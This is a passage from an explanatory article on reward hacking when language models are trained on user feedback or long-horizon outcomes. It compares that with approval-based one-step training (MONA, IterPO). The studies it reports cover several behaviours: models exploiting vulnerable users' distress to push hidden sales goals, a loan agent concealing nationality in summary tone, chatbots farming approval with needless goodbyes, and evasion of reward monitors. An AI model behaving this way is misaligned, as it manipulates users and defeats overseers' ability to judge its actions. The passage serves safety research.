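The study's largest model was the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, so as a test of models it is now mainly of historical interest. It is also weak evidence about long horizons, because the conversations lasted one or two turns and the targeting of susceptible users appeared in single replies. Runs with up to ten steps were unstable and didn't produce noticeably more harm. Short-sighted training alone would not have prevented the targeting, because users' immediate feedback already rewarded it. To prevent it, an overseer's approval would have had to replace or outweigh that feedback.

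### Real users and newer models

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot on a signal of user approval. They trained a reward model to predict which replies would receive a heart emoji, then combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety to train the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. In tests on real users, with at least a million prompts per version, giving hearts a small weight in training increased the number of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight increased it by 28%. Helpfulness, as scored by a reward model, fell by 4% and 16% respectively.

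The exploit was mild. People often give a heart to the last message of a friendly conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye even when the user wasn't leaving. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions. Optimising over more turns might have helped, since a reward for the rest of the conversation would have penalised needless goodbyes. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where some users may be vulnerable, but Han and colleagues did not test whether the model treated such users differently.

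*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including recent ones, for that difference. The researchers gave each model a business's hidden sales goal and had it reply to a customer who mentioned a personal difficulty. Twelve models used the customer's distress or money trouble to push the goal. When openly instructed to pursue the goal, nine open models did this 10.4 percentage points more often with customers who said money was tight than with customers who said it wasn't, after subtracting the difference found without a goal. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol was the exception among the 15, pushing the goal in at most 2.1% of replies.

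The experiment shows that most of these models can already behave this way when a goal calls for it, so they would have less to learn from training. Because they were following instructions, it doesn't show that training on user feedback would teach them the same behaviour. The study also shows that the behaviour is hard for an overseer to recognise. Language models without special training averaged at most 62% accuracy at identifying exploitative replies, where guessing would score 50%. Models trained for the purpose reached 79%, but did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data.

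### Approval or predicted outcomes

IterPO and MONA both train one step at a time, but they score the step differently. IterPO's Q-function learns from the returns in recorded conversations. In the example with the two kinds of tests, easy tests would have higher returns in those conversations, so the Q-function would give them 1.0 and thorough tests 0.7, the same totals as in ordinary multi-turn training. Optimising one step at a time therefore does not prevent the exploit if the score for that step already includes the exploit's later reward.

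Farquhar and colleagues tested a similar arrangement in the loan task. A frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the reward for that decision replaced an overseer's judgement as the approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality, this time through the tone of the summary, and the frozen copy responded to it. IterPO's Q-function estimates the average result of continuations like the frozen copy's, so it would probably have the same problem. Jiang and colleagues' negotiation experiments do not test this, because a program calculated the value of each deal and the agent had no obvious way to distort it.

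IterPO is partly protected at first because its Q-function describes the current policy. If that policy never completes an exploit, the log contains no reward for setting one up. Once the policy occasionally completes it, though, each round can make the first step more valuable, just as asking about football became worthwhile once the policy made better use of the user's answers.

In sales, a misleading message that leads to a purchase would get a high Q-value. An overseer who read the message could reject it regardless of the outcome.

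More accurate predictions don't solve this problem. Farquhar and colleagues describe an overseer who asks a prediction market how well each loan summary will score. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the exploit without understanding it. In the safest kind of approval, the overseer judges whether the action would help them carry out their own plan. The main experiments used a less restrictive kind, in which the overseer judges whether they can see why the action is useful.

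Good approval may be hard to automate. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect overseer in the grid puzzle with simple classifiers trained to recognise intended behaviour and exploits. The best agent never used the exploit, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval. Most settings had only one run, and training was hundreds of times shorter than in the original experiment, so longer training might change either result. An agent that usually fails also has little opportunity to exploit anything. And the classifiers learned from labelled examples of exploits, which wouldn't exist for an exploit nobody had recognised.

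### Shorter horizons or better rewards

The strongest reason to train on whole interactions is that outcomes can correct an overseer's mistakes, such as preferring a presumptuous answer to a clarifying question. Overseers can also miss good strategies, and relying on their judgement brings little safety benefit in tasks with reliable rewards, such as mathematics with known answers. When an exploit appears, developers can often fix the reward, as Cursor did when its coding model asked too many questions.

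That approach requires someone to notice the exploit before it does serious harm. Cursor could see that its model had stopped editing code, but a hidden signal in a loan summary or a manipulative reply to one user in fifty is much harder to spot. Adding a monitor to the reward can make matters worse, because ordinary training rewards a model for evading the monitor as well as for behaving properly. MONA is more attractive where mistakes would be serious and nobody can reliably judge the finished result.

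Better rewards would reduce the number of cases in which developers have to choose. If a reward captured exactly what they wanted, looking further ahead would only help. Hidden tests, like those in *RLEF*, would remove the incentive to write easy tests in the programming task. But someone has to know the right answer to write a hidden test, and there is no equivalent for advice whose effects appear months later. The filter in the booking experiment was also meant to improve the training signal, and the model learned a less obvious way around it. MONA requires good judgement too, but only about one step at a time, which is easier than judging a long strategy with unfamiliar consequences.

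A compromise is to count rewards from the next few steps and use approval for everything after them. In the grid puzzle, longer horizons made the exploit more common, but with unreliable approval the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task. When the researchers changed the puzzle so that the exploit took more steps, the agent could use a longer horizon without learning the exploit. Outside a puzzle, developers won't know how many steps an exploit takes, so they would have to choose the horizon cautiously.
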